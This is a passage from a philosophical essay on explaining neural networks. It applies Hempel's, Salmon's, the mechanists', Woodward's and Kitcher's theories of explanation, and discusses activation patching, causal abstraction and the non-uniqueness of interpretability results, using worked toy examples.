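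Nonlinearity does not rule out laws either. When a gas warms by ten degrees, how much it expands depends on its pressure, and physicists have a law that relates the two. In the absolute-value network, raising the input from 3 to 4 raises the output, while raising it from −4 to −3 lowers the output, and y = |x| covers both cases. The function a ResNet-18 computes takes much longer to write out, but it also has no exceptions.

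The objection does apply to anyone who wants a law about familiar features. A radiologist might ask whether the network graded a mammogram as dense because of a white area near the chest wall. The list of weights connects pixels to grades and contains nothing about white areas. Researchers might find a reliable rule about white areas, but there may be none. Hempel's model requires only that the grade follow from true premises that include laws, so under that model the derivation from pixels is an explanation even if the radiologist has no use for it.

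### Are weights laws?

Páez has a better argument about generality. Hempel required laws to be general in form and denied that a finite list of particular facts, however long, could be one. "The weight from the input to the second hidden unit is −1" is a particular fact about one network. A description of the breast-density network contains about 11 million such facts, and Erasmus and colleagues put them among the lawlike premises, which is a mistake by Hempel's standard.

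It is possible to repair the derivation by moving the weights to the conditions:

L. Any network with one input x and two ReLU hidden units returns y = v₁ × ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ × ReLU(w₂x), where w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights and v₁ and v₂ are the outgoing weights.
C₁. In this network w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1.
C₂. The input is x = −3.
E. The output is 3.

L is completely general, but it is true by definition, because a network that returned anything else would not be a network of this kind. Hempel and Oppenheim allow such statements to count as lawlike, and give the example "A rose is a rose". However, they also want the laws in an explanation of an observed event, taken together, to have factual content. The derivation therefore needs at least one law about the physical world. One suitable law is that computers of a certain type carry out the operations specified by the programs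 they run. Engineers can explain this by the physics of the circuits.

A law about one type of computer may seem too narrow to be a law of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim handle similar cases by distinguishing fundamental laws, which must not refer to particular objects, from derivative laws, which follow from fundamental ones and may refer to them. Galileo's law of falling bodies concerns only the earth, but it follows from Newton's laws together with the earth's mass and radius. They even suggest that the claim that the "sixteen ice cubes in the freezing tray of this refrigerator" are all colder than 10 degrees might count as lawlike, because wider laws account for it. By contrast, if every apple in a certain basket happens to be red, no wider law accounts for this, and the generalisation does not explain why any of the apples is red.

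On this test, even the statement "whenever this network receives x, it returns |x|" is closer to the statement about the ice cubes than to the one about the apples. It follows from the way the computer works and the weights in the file. It also holds for inputs that nobody has tried. If somebody had entered 7, the network would have returned 7, whereas a green apple put in the basket would not have turned red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, Hempel agreed that a statement that supports "what if" claims in this way shows a sign of being a law, though he thought such claims too problematic to use in defining one. A law can cover only the finite number of possible digital mammograms of a given size, since only fundamental laws need unlimited scope.

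Páez could reply that a trained network is still a custom-made, single-purpose device, and that the features it uses may not correspond to anything outside its training data. That is a reason to call its regularities narrow, but it is hard to decide whether they are too narrow to be laws because philosophers have no agreed definition of a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mendel's law of segregation has exceptions, yet biologists use it in explanations. Some philosophers conclude that it is still a law, and others that explanations don't need laws. Páez's point refutes the claim that weights are laws, but the output still follows from general statements with the weights as conditions.

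Páez raises the related objection that Hempel's models explain only particular events, so they could at most explain single outputs and never the function that a network computes. But Hempel and Oppenheim say that physicists explain regularities such as Galileo's law and the law of refraction by deriving them from wider laws. The derivation of y = |x| from L₁, L₂ and L₃ has the same structure. As Páez notes, however, Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that explaining laws raised problems they could not solve, and their formal definition covers only particular events.

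### Weights that make no difference

A complete list of weights can also include too much. Suppose somebody adds a third hidden unit to the absolute-value network, with an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 0:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0 × ReLU(5x)

If the input is 4, the third unit's activation is 20, the highest in the network, but it adds nothing to the output. The complete list now has six weights, and the derivation that uses all six is valid and has true premises. Yet the weight of 5 is as irrelevant to the output as the witch's wand is to whether the salt dissolves.

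Erasmus and colleagues discuss the hexed salt and say that irrelevant premises make a DN explanation worse without defeating it. They add that the complexity of highly accurate networks is "not irrelevant in this way". But the three-unit network is perfectly accurate, and part of its complexity is irrelevant in this way. Hempel and Oppenheim may also be stricter about irrelevant premises. If their second requirement means that the derivation must need every law in it, the six-weight version fails as long as it includes the line about the third unit's activation. If it means only that the derivation must need at least one law, the six-weight version passes.

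Which weights are irrelevant depends on what is being explained. In the original network with the input −3, the first hidden unit has an activation of 0, so its outgoing weight could be 1,000 instead of 1 without affecting the output. Its incoming weight could be any positive number. The second unit's weights do matter, but other values would also give 3, such as −2 and 0.5 instead of −1 and 1. For the input 5, the first unit's weights matter instead, and the second unit's outgoing weight makes no difference.

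The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a test that captures this. Within a class A, a property C is relevant to an outcome B only if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

that is, only if the probability of B changes once we take C into account. In Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The probability that a man becomes pregnant is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant and do not explain anything. Now take all the two-unit networks that match the original except perhaps in the first outgoing weight, and give each of them the input −3. The probability that the output is 3 is 1, whatever that weight is. By Salmon's test, the exact value of the weight is no part of the explanation.

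The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about Railton's ideal text. Economists can explain an event without mentioning the physics of every particle involved, and adding more of that physics would not obviously improve their explanation. Most of the detail would be irrelevant, and no one could carry out the calculation. A computer can easily do the calculation for a network, but the problem of irrelevant detail remains.

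Real networks seem to contain a lot of irrelevant complexity, since some work almost as well without 19 of every 20 weights. In the breast-density network, that would be about 10.5 million of its 11 million weights. Such cases are evidence against the view that the complexity of accurate networks is always relevant, but they do not show that 19 of every 20 premises are irrelevant to a given output. Researchers often retrain the remaining weights, which may then do some of what the removed ones did.

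A small loss of performance is also an average over many inputs. Suppose the breast-density network and a reduced copy each sort mammograms into dense and not dense, and each matches the radiologists on about 87 out of 100. If the two make their mistakes on different mammograms, they will give different answers for about 26 of the 100. A weight that hardly affects the average could still determine the grade of one woman's mammogram. To find out, researchers would have to remove only that weight and run the same mammogram through the network again.

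Doing this for one weight at a time is not enough either. Imagine a network that classifies a mammogram as dense if its score is above 4. Two hidden units each add 5 to the score, for a total of 10. If researchers remove one unit, the score falls to 5 and the classification stays the same, so each unit looks irrelevant when tested alone. If they remove both, the score falls to 0 and the classification changes.

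## Can a network's behaviour be explained by causes, mechanisms or mathematical structure?

A researcher who removes a hidden unit and checks whether the classification changes is looking for causes. Hempel's models seem to leave out causes, as the flagpole and hexed salt examples suggest. But philosophers disagree about what a causal explanation is. Wesley Salmon's theory is about physical processes, the "new mechanists'" theory is about parts and what they do, and James Woodward's is about what would change if somebody intervened. Erasmus and colleagues apply the first two theories to neural networks. Páez replies that neither fits, because a network is a piece of mathematics and contains no causes.

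### Salmon's causal processes

In Salmon's 1984 theory, a causal process is one that can carry a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. A moving car is a causal process because a scratch on its door travels with it. The car's shadow is not, because a bump in a wall distorts the shadow only while it passes over the bump. A causal interaction happens when two processes meet and at least one of them remains changed afterwards, as when particles collide. For Salmon, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the pattern of processes and interactions that makes up the world.

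Erasmus and colleagues would explain a network's output in this way by describing how its units receive signals and pass them along connections, much as neurons do across synapses. Páez calls this description "purely analogical", because the units pass each other approximations of real numbers, and numbers do not physically interact. Since an analogy is not a true description, Páez concludes that this kind of explanation violates factivity.

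A function on paper causes nothing, but a radiologist who wants a grade for a mammogram has to run the network on a computer, and a running network is a physical system. When a computer runs the absolute-value network with the input −3, some voltages represent −3 and others represent the weight −1. The processor combines them, and the resulting voltages represent 3. If a fault changed one of these voltages, the error would carry through to the later steps, so it would be a mark in Salmon's sense.

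Páez grants that the electronics are causal but thinks this does not help. He says nobody could match the physical events to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers, and the philosopher Juan Durán has argued that each run of a program uses different physical components. Neither point is convincing. Engineers design computers so that physical states correspond to numbers, and a programmer can locate an activation in memory and read it. Each run stores the activation in some physical location, even if that location changes between runs.

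Salmon's theory has a different drawback, which is that it does not identify which processes matter. The processor also warms the air around it, which is a causal process but does not help to explain why the output is 3. An explanation that traced every voltage would be far longer than the list of weights and no more selective.

### Entities and activities

Machamer, Darden and Craver gave the new mechanists' theory its best-known form in 2000. They hold that explaining a phenomenon means showing how it regularly arises from organised entities and activities. The entities are the parts of the mechanism, and the activities are what those parts do. In a heart, for example, chambers contract and valves open and close. Mechanisms can also contain smaller mechanisms, such as the one that makes a chamber contract.

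*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies mechanistic explanation to networks that classify images, such as the breast-density network. The entities include units, layers and filters (small grids of weights). The activities include sliding a filter across the image, turning negative results into 0 with ReLU and merging neighbouring results into one. The process starts when an image comes in and ends when the last layer turns its scores into a probability for each class.

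Páez objects that the new mechanists' entities have physical locations and that a network contains no genuine mechanism of this kind. Rabiza partly concedes this, since most networks run as matrix multiplications on ordinary processors, and except on some special chips, no physical component corresponds to, say, the second hidden unit. A strict mechanist also wants an explanation to include every causally relevant part.

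Rabiza replies that the description of a network can serve as a "mechanism sketch", Piccinini and Craver's term for an explanation that leaves out some structural detail. The sketch still requires a machine that runs the network to have enough separate states to represent the different activations, and to change them according to the right rules, but the machine could be electronic, mechanical or magnetic. Other physical details matter only in special cases, such as when the processor in a self-driving car is too slow to recognise images in time.

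This answer is reasonable, since biologists also describe the heart as a pump without listing its molecules, but it leaves open which parts an explanation should mention. "The units multiply, add and apply ReLU" mentions entities and activities, but it is equally true of a network that grades mammograms and one that plays Go. Millière and Buckner warn against mistaking such a redescription for an explanation in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024). They think even a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless, on its own, for explaining what it does in a specific context. Erasmus and colleagues could accept that such a description is useless to people and still call it an explanation.

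Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend looking for more informative parts, as biologists do when they study organisms. Researchers divide a behaviour into smaller tasks (decomposition), find the parts that perform each task (localisation) and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. About 50,000 weights contribute to these units. Olah's team traced the connections back to the input and found that early units respond to simple edges, which later units combine into lines and then into curves. They also showed the network artificial curves in different colours, to rule out the possibility that the units recognised only certain curved objects.

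One of the researchers then followed this account to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and the new units responded to images much as the original ones did. This is good evidence that the account describes a working way to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects them in exactly this way, because different mechanisms can produce similar responses.

### What would change under intervention?

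On Woodward's theory, as Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables stay fixed. Causes in this sense need not involve collisions or physical parts. We explain Y by citing such causes, and so answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, making a flagpole taller lengthens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the flagpole's height.

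Suppose the absolute-value network receives the input −3. A researcher pauses the program at some point, overwrites one number and lets the program continue:

| Intervention | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Set the second hidden unit to 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Set the second hidden unit to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the first hidden unit to 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
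| Overwrite the output with 7 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Changing the second hidden unit changes the output, so the unit is a cause of the output. Overwriting the output leaves both hidden units and the input unchanged, so the output is not a cause of any of them. Woodward's theory therefore accounts for why the output 3 does not explain the input −3.

The first hidden unit is also a cause under this definition, even though its activation is 0, because setting the activation to 2 changes the output. Its outgoing weight is not a cause for this input, because changing the weight doesn't affect the output while the activation is 0. So this kind of explanation can leave out some of the weights that made the full list too long.

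When a researcher sets the second activation to 5, they change the contents of a computer's memory, and the screen then shows 5 instead of 3. The statement "if the second activation were 5, the output would be 5" also follows from the network's equation, which might suggest that the explanation is still mathematical. But the equation predicts a physical event, just as Newton's laws predict where a ball will land.

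Páez partly agrees, calling a theory like Woodward's a more natural choice for neural networks because it does not depend on physical laws, mechanisms or processes. Erasmus and colleagues avoided such theories because they considered them highly pragmatic, meaning that what counts as an explanation depends on people's purposes, and thought this conflicted with the indefeasibility thesis. The conflict seems avoidable, because Woodward's definition of a cause does not mention anyone's purposes. People's purposes affect which what-if questions they want an explanation to answer, but a complicated answer to the chosen questions can be as true as a simple one.

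### Activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain networks by finding the internal parts and interactions that produce their behaviour. Much of their work consists of interventions in Woodward's sense, to which networks are unusually well suited. Neuroscientists can disturb only a few parts of a living brain at a time, and not very precisely. As Kästner and Crook point out, researchers studying a network can perform any experiment they can think of and observe all its consequences.

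Observing a network without intervening on it can mislead. In probing, researchers train a small extra model to read some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, this shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

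The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a unit and seeing what gets worse. The results can be hard to interpret because one unit often helps to represent several features (properties of the input or the task that the network represents internally), and switching it off disturbs all of them. Activation patching is more precise. Millière and Buckner describe it in three steps:

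1. Researchers give a language model the text "The capital of France is" and store its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. They give it "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin".
3. They run the German text again, but replace the activation of one component with the stored activation from the French text.

If the model now outputs "Paris", or gives it a higher probability, the component carries information that the model uses to determine the capital. Researchers repeat this test on many components to find a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable task.

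Patching can reveal how the absolute-value network works, but it can also mislead. For the input 5 the network's hidden activations are 5 and 0, and for −3 they are 0 and 3. If a researcher runs −3 but patches in the second unit's activation from the run on 5, the output is 0 + 0 = 0. Patching in only the first unit's activation gives 5 + 3 = 8. The output becomes 5 only when both are patched. The output of 8 comes from a state that no input could produce, because the two hidden units are never active together. What a network does in such a state may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

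### Matching an algorithm to a network

Patching identifies which components affect the network's behaviour but does not show what they compute. To find out, researchers can propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a general theory of such tests, which covers activation patching and many related methods. On this theory, an explanation is an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network.

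Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theory to Woodward's. They treat an explanation by computation as a kind of causal explanation, though they note that some philosophers deny this. Their requirement is that

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

where N is the network, A is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates this intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. In other words, researchers must get the same result whether they intervene on the network and translate what happens, or translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the algorithm.

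Their example is a network with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄, and answers yes if the two checks give the same result. In the network, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and two more do the same for x₃ and x₄. Both units in a pair output 0 if the inputs match, but only one does if they differ. So equal activations translate into "these inputs match". After a further layer, an output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no.

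Take the inputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the algorithm's answer is no, and the network's output is positive. Suppose a researcher changes the result of the algorithm's first check from "match" to "differ". Both checks now have the same result, so the answer becomes yes. To make the corresponding change in the network, the researcher replaces the activations of the first two hidden units, which are both 0, with 1 and 0, the values they would have if the first pair were 1 and 0. The output falls to 0, which also means yes. The algorithm passes this test and all the others of this kind. With larger networks, researchers usually try a sample of such swaps and report the percentage in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

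Causal abstraction also provides a reply to Páez's claim that any simplified model of a network must be false in places. The algorithm in the example omits whether a pair that differs was 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, but it does not misrepresent this detail.

### What if several explanations fit?

The idea behind causal abstraction dates from the 1960s, when some philosophers proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the steps of the computation. Critics replied that this condition is too easy to satisfy, because with a sufficiently artificial mapping even the successive states of a rock would count as a calculation. Geiger and colleagues also require the mapping to get the effects of interventions right. This rules out many artificial cases, but two results from 2025 suggest that it does not rule out enough.

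In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to search all its possible circuits.

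They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where they fitted. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. In further networks, increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

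A single hidden unit can show where some of these interpretations come from. Suppose the unit adds two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation of at least 1 as "true", the unit computes "A or B". If we count only 2 as "true", it computes "A and B". Both descriptions fit the unit's activations for all four combinations of inputs.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the right level, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs or detect deception. This view is sensible, but it does not fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who found competing explanations even when they kept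 the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed.

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss several replies. One is that explanations need not be unique if they allow people to predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Another is to tighten the criteria, for example by requiring a causal reason for everything that a circuit leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation. They also acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from their toy networks, though they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

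Some of the conflict may disappear if we specify what each circuit is supposed to explain. In the example of two hidden units that each add 5 to a score with a threshold of 4, either unit is enough for the classification when the other is missing. The claims that each unit is sufficient would conflict only if somebody claimed that one of them was *the* circuit responsible for the result. In the intact network both units contribute, so a complete causal explanation has to include both. Specifying what each circuit explains does not help to choose between two algorithms that assign different tasks to the same unit.

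*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more radical problem. Networks often spread information over many units, so researchers may transform a layer's activations before matching them to an algorithm. Most use linear transformations that rotate or reflect the space of activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task can be matched to every network that solves the task.

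The two most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead to it. A complicated enough transformation can then identify the input from the activations and, after an intervention, supply activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The transformation contains all the structure of the algorithm, and the network contributes very little.

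Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tested whether the models follow an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With non-linear transformations of the models' internal states, the algorithm matched the models' behaviour under intervention in 100 per cent of cases, even for untrained models with random weights. An algorithm that fits untrained models as well as trained ones can hardly explain how the trained models do the task.

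With linear transformations, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as an intuitive reason to prefer linear transformations but admit they cannot justify the preference formally. There is also evidence that networks represent some features non-linearly, and a rule allowing only linear transformations would miss these.

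A better safeguard may be to test explanations on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues found the transformation using one set of names and tested it on another, the match no longer held. An account of how a model picks out the person who receives the mango ought to work for people with other names. Geiger and colleagues likewise suggest that the debate about which mappings to allow should focus on generalisation and prediction. The new cases have to be different enough, though, because the non-linear transformations did generalise to new sentences as long as the names were familiar.

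Neither result supports the strongest version of the black-box thesis, that no explanation exists. Méloux and colleagues found too many candidate explanations, and Sutter and colleagues showed that one way of testing them is worthless without further restrictions. Both results give researchers reason to be less confident that the algorithm they have found is the one the network uses.

### Do large networks have parts?

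Mechanistic explanations also assume that a network has parts whose contributions can be studied more or less separately. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, doubts that this is generally true of large networks. What each component does may depend on so many others that the number of interactions to track becomes enormous. For example, 100 components can form 4,950 pairs, but about 10³⁰ groups of any size. Success with toy networks does not guarantee that researchers can break a large one down into parts in an informative way.

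Kästner and Crook are more optimistic. Researchers don't have to examine billions of weights one at a time, because the same pattern can recur many times in a network, and a fairly abstract description is often enough. If they lack the right concepts for what they find, they can invent some, as biologists have long done. Findings about one network may also apply to others with a similar design.

Whether a network can be divided into meaningful parts is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks and between behaviours. Even if a network could not be divided this way, its behaviour would still have causes in Woodward's sense, because changing an activation would still change the output. Woodward's kind of explanation could therefore survive, but the new mechanists' kind would fail because there would be no short list of parts with a task for each.

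### Explanations from mathematical structure

Rabiza proposes supplementing mechanistic explanations with topological ones, which are generally not causal. In mathematics, topology is the study of properties that survive stretching and bending but not tearing or gluing, such as the number of holes in an object. Scientists who study networks, from food webs to friendships, also use the word for patterns of connection, such as the average number of steps from one member to another.

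Rabiza relies on an account by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. A topological property F of a system explains an empirical property G under four conditions:

- the system has F;
- it has G (or another system does);
- if it had had a different topological property instead of F, G would have been different too;
- F answers the question of why G occurs.

The simplest example, which Rabiza takes from Olah, is a network that has to separate two groups of numbers. Group A consists of the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3. Group B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. The activation function is a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that always rises. If the network has only one hidden unit, its score rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant as the input increases from −1 to 1. Group A's scores therefore lie between those of the two halves of group B, and no single threshold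 can separate the groups. Adding more layers with one unit each does not help, because the score still only rises, only falls or stays constant.

A network with two hidden units can do the task. One unit can switch on when x is above −1/2 and the other when x is above 1/2. The network then assigns a number to group A if the first unit is on and the second is off. The absolute-value network also works, since it returns at most 1/3 for group A and at least 2/3 for group B.

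Rabiza concludes that having one hidden unit topologically explains why the network fails. The argument about rising and falling scores is a proof, so the failure is certain. But Rabiza is not careful enough with Kostić's third condition, claiming that the network would classify the numbers accurately if it had two or more hidden units. It would do so only if training found suitable weights, and training can fail, as it does when both incoming weights of an absolute-value network start out positive.

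Rabiza also infers from the example that data with n dimensions require n + 1 hidden units. This cannot be true of all data, because one unit is enough when a straight line can separate two groups of points. It is more plausible when one group surrounds the other, like a ring around a disc.

### Is a count of units a topological property?

The number of units in a network is perhaps topological in the loose sense that network scientists use, since it depends only on the diagram of units and connections and not on where anyone draws the units. But it is hardly a pattern of connection, and if it counts as topological, so does almost any fact about a network's layout.

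The number of units in a network is not a topological property in the strict mathematical sense. Adding a point in the middle of a line that joins two others gives the diagram one more point but leaves its topology the same, because each shape can be stretched into the other. The number of dimensions is a better candidate. One hidden unit represents every input as a point on a line, and two units represent it as a point on a plane. Topologists can prove that stretching cannot turn a line into a plane. The only path between the two halves of group B on a line runs through group A, but a plane has room for a path around it. Rabiza also describes the dimension of the hidden layer as a topological constraint, and it is a better explanation than the number of units.

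Even the dimension explains the failure only in combination with the activation function. The hidden unit uses a sigmoid, which can stretch and squash the line but cannot fold it. If it used the absolute value instead, one unit would be enough, because it would fold the line at 0 and put both halves of group B on the same side.

It is also debatable whether the explanation is non-causal. An engineer can add a hidden unit, retrain the network and see the failure disappear, so the number of units looks like a cause in Woodward's sense. Rabiza accepts that causal and topological structure coincide in such a small network. Still, the mathematical argument explains why every network of this design must fail, whatever its weights and however long it is trained. No intervention on a particular network could explain that, and the weights of a failed network explain only why that network failed.

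For larger networks, the evidence is mostly weaker. In one study that Rabiza discusses, Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 network layouts at random and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy was strongly correlated with how much path lengths varied within a network. Rabiza gives theoretical reasons to think this variation matters, since short paths make training easier and long ones allow more complex processing. But changing a layout changes many properties at once, and a correlation alone does not show which of them affected accuracy. Rabiza grants that most such accounts are only candidate explanations.

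Gabrielsson and Carlsson came closer to a proper test. They found that the filters in the first layer of image networks tend to form a circle, with each filter detecting edges at a slightly different angle from the last until every angle is covered. They then trained otherwise identical networks on handwritten digits, some with first-layer filters fixed in an ideal circle, some with random filters and some free to learn their own. When tested on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen, those with the ideal circle did substantially better than the others. This is evidence that adding the circle improves performance, but they did not test whether a network that had already learned the circle would do worse without it.

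## Must an explanation be simple or unifying?

A radiologist who complains that 11 million weights explain nothing may mean only that there are too many of them. The theories of explanation considered so far give little support to this complaint, because they judge each explanation by itself and set no limit on its length. The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended a theory that seems to set a limit. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher 1981) presents it as an alternative to Hempel's models, and *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (Kitcher 1989) works it out in detail. On this theory, an argument explains something only if it belongs to the set of arguments that best unifies what scientists believe.

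### Argument patterns

Kitcher starts with K, the statements that scientists accept at a given time. They can derive some of these from others in many ways. The collection of derivations that best unifies K is the "explanatory store", E(K).

To compare collections, Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead of individual arguments. A pattern consists of a schematic argument, in which letters replace some of the words, together with filling instructions, which say what may replace each letter. It also has a classification, which says which lines are premises and how the others follow from them. Ducheyne, in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, quotes Kitcher's pattern for a single moving body in Newtonian mechanics. In slightly different words, it runs:

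1. A force β acts on α.
2. α has the acceleration γ.
3. Force equals mass times acceleration.
4. So β equals the mass of α times γ.
5. δ = θ.

The filling instructions are to replace α with the name of a body, β with a formula for the force on it, γ with its acceleration, δ with its position and θ with a formula for its position at any time. The first three lines are premises, the fourth follows by substitution, and the fifth by solving the equation.

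Gravity pulls a falling 2-kilogram stone down with a force of 2 × 9.8 = 19.6 newtons, so the stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared and falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. A spring that pulls a 1-kilogram weight back with 4 newtons for every metre of stretch gives the weight an acceleration of −4 times its displacement. Solving this equation shows that the weight swings back and forth about once every 3.14 seconds. Both derivations follow the same five lines, even though the stone and the weight move quite differently.

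A collection of derivations unifies K better if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer patterns and uses more stringent ones. A pattern is stringent if it is hard to satisfy. "If P then Q; P; therefore Q" is not stringent, because any sentences can replace P and Q, so an astrologer could use it as well as a physicist. Newton's pattern is more stringent because it requires forces, masses and accelerations. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing the three criteria and accepts that sometimes there may be no fact about which collection is best.

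The theory rules out the hex as an explanation of why hexed salt dissolves. Chemists derive the dissolving of salt from its molecular structure, and their pattern covers hexed and unhexed salt alike. If we explained the dissolving by the hex, we would either have to give up the chemists' pattern, and so leave unhexed salt unexplained, or use two patterns where one is enough. Similarly, we can explain a flagpole's height by how it was made and what has happened to it since, and the same pattern works for mountains and stars. A pattern that derives heights from shadows would fail for anything in the dark. Kitcher also forbids merging two patterns with an artificial predicate such as "either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride".

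Barnes (1992) objects that unification cannot account for the direction of explanation. Using Newton's laws, astronomers can calculate where Mars was last year from its present position and motion as easily as they can calculate where it will be next year. The backward pattern of calculation looks as general and as stringent as the forward one, but the present position of Mars does not explain where it was last year. This suggests that unification is not sufficient for explanation, but an argument that networks are unexplainable depends on the claim that unification is necessary.

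Ducheyne gives a reason to doubt that as well. On certain days the water in the harbour of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, stays still. Newton explained this by supposing that two equal tides reach the harbour by different routes, six hours apart, so that one rises as the other falls. Explaining the tides in other harbours takes different facts, and Ducheyne concludes that the explanation comes from causes and not from a standard pattern. But filling instructions allow a pattern to take different facts in different cases, so a pattern with places for the routes and the delays would fit Batsha and many other harbours. So it matters whether a fact is part of a pattern or only fills a place in it, and the same question arises for a network's weights.

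### Prasetya's argument

In 2022 Yunus Prasetya used Kitcher's theory to argue against the indefeasibility thesis, the claim that added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. Prasetya grants that the thesis holds for the theories that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher discussed, but argues that it fails on Kitcher's theory, which requires an explanation to derive a wide range of conclusions from few principles.

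The example is again the network that grades breast density. Prasetya treats the steps from an image to a grade as an argument and checks it against Kitcher's criteria. The argument is stringent enough, since it accepts only numbers that represent pixels. But it has an enormous number of schematic premises, because every weight counts as one, and all its conclusions are about breast tissue. Prasetya infers that neither this network nor AI systems in general unify.

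Counting premises is a mistake. Kitcher considers a trade-off between few premises and many conclusions, an idea suggested by Michael Friedman's work, but then counts patterns of argument instead of premises. An instance of one of his patterns can be very long. His pattern for molecular genetics includes a line for the DNA sequence of every version of the relevant genes, and a single gene can be thousands of letters long. Those letters fill places in the pattern and do not add new patterns.

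Weights can do the same. A schematic line for many networks is: "Each unit in layer n multiplies the activations of layer n − 1 by the weights W, adds the results and applies the function f." With suitable replacements for W and f, it covers the absolute-value network as well as one that plays Go. A ResNet-18 needs a few more lines, such as one for the connections that skip layers, but these also apply to thousands of other networks. Kitcher also requires anyone who accepts a pattern to accept every valid derivation that fits it and has accepted premises. Someone who uses a pattern to explain the orbit of Mars must also accept it for Venus. By the same rule, nobody can accept the calculation for a network with four weights and reject the one for a network with 11 million because it is longer.

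Prasetya's point about breast tissue addresses a different question. We were asking whether anyone can explain the network's grades, but Prasetya asks what range of phenomena we can derive *from* the network, as if the network were a theory and breast tissue the thing to be explained. We can learn only about temperature from a thermometer, but the laws physicists use to explain why its mercury rises cover far more than thermometers. Likewise, the explanation of a network with a narrow task can use principles that apply much more widely.

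### Does a less unifying derivation still explain?

Erasmus and Brunet (2022) give a different reply in *Interpretability and Unification*. They concede that adding a description of a network to our explanations may make the set less unified. But they distinguish good explanations from explanations in general, and hold that a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, though it advances our understanding less.

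Kitcher's text does not support this. He writes that a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store" to count as an acceptable ideal explanation, and the store is the set that unifies best, not any set that unifies to some degree. This requirement also rules out the hex as an explanation of why the salt dissolved. A set containing both the chemists' derivations and the one about the hex still unifies a great deal, so if belonging to such a set were enough, the hex would count as an explanation.

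Kitcher does relax the rule in some ways. An explanation may use a new pattern if it would belong to the store once scientists had rationally accepted it, and Newton's mechanics can still explain even though scientists no longer believe it is exactly true. Neither exception lets in a derivation merely because it belongs to a second-best set. Erasmus and Brunet also quote Kitcher's remark that the explanatory store contains only deductive arguments, but this doesn't imply that every deductive argument is an explanation.

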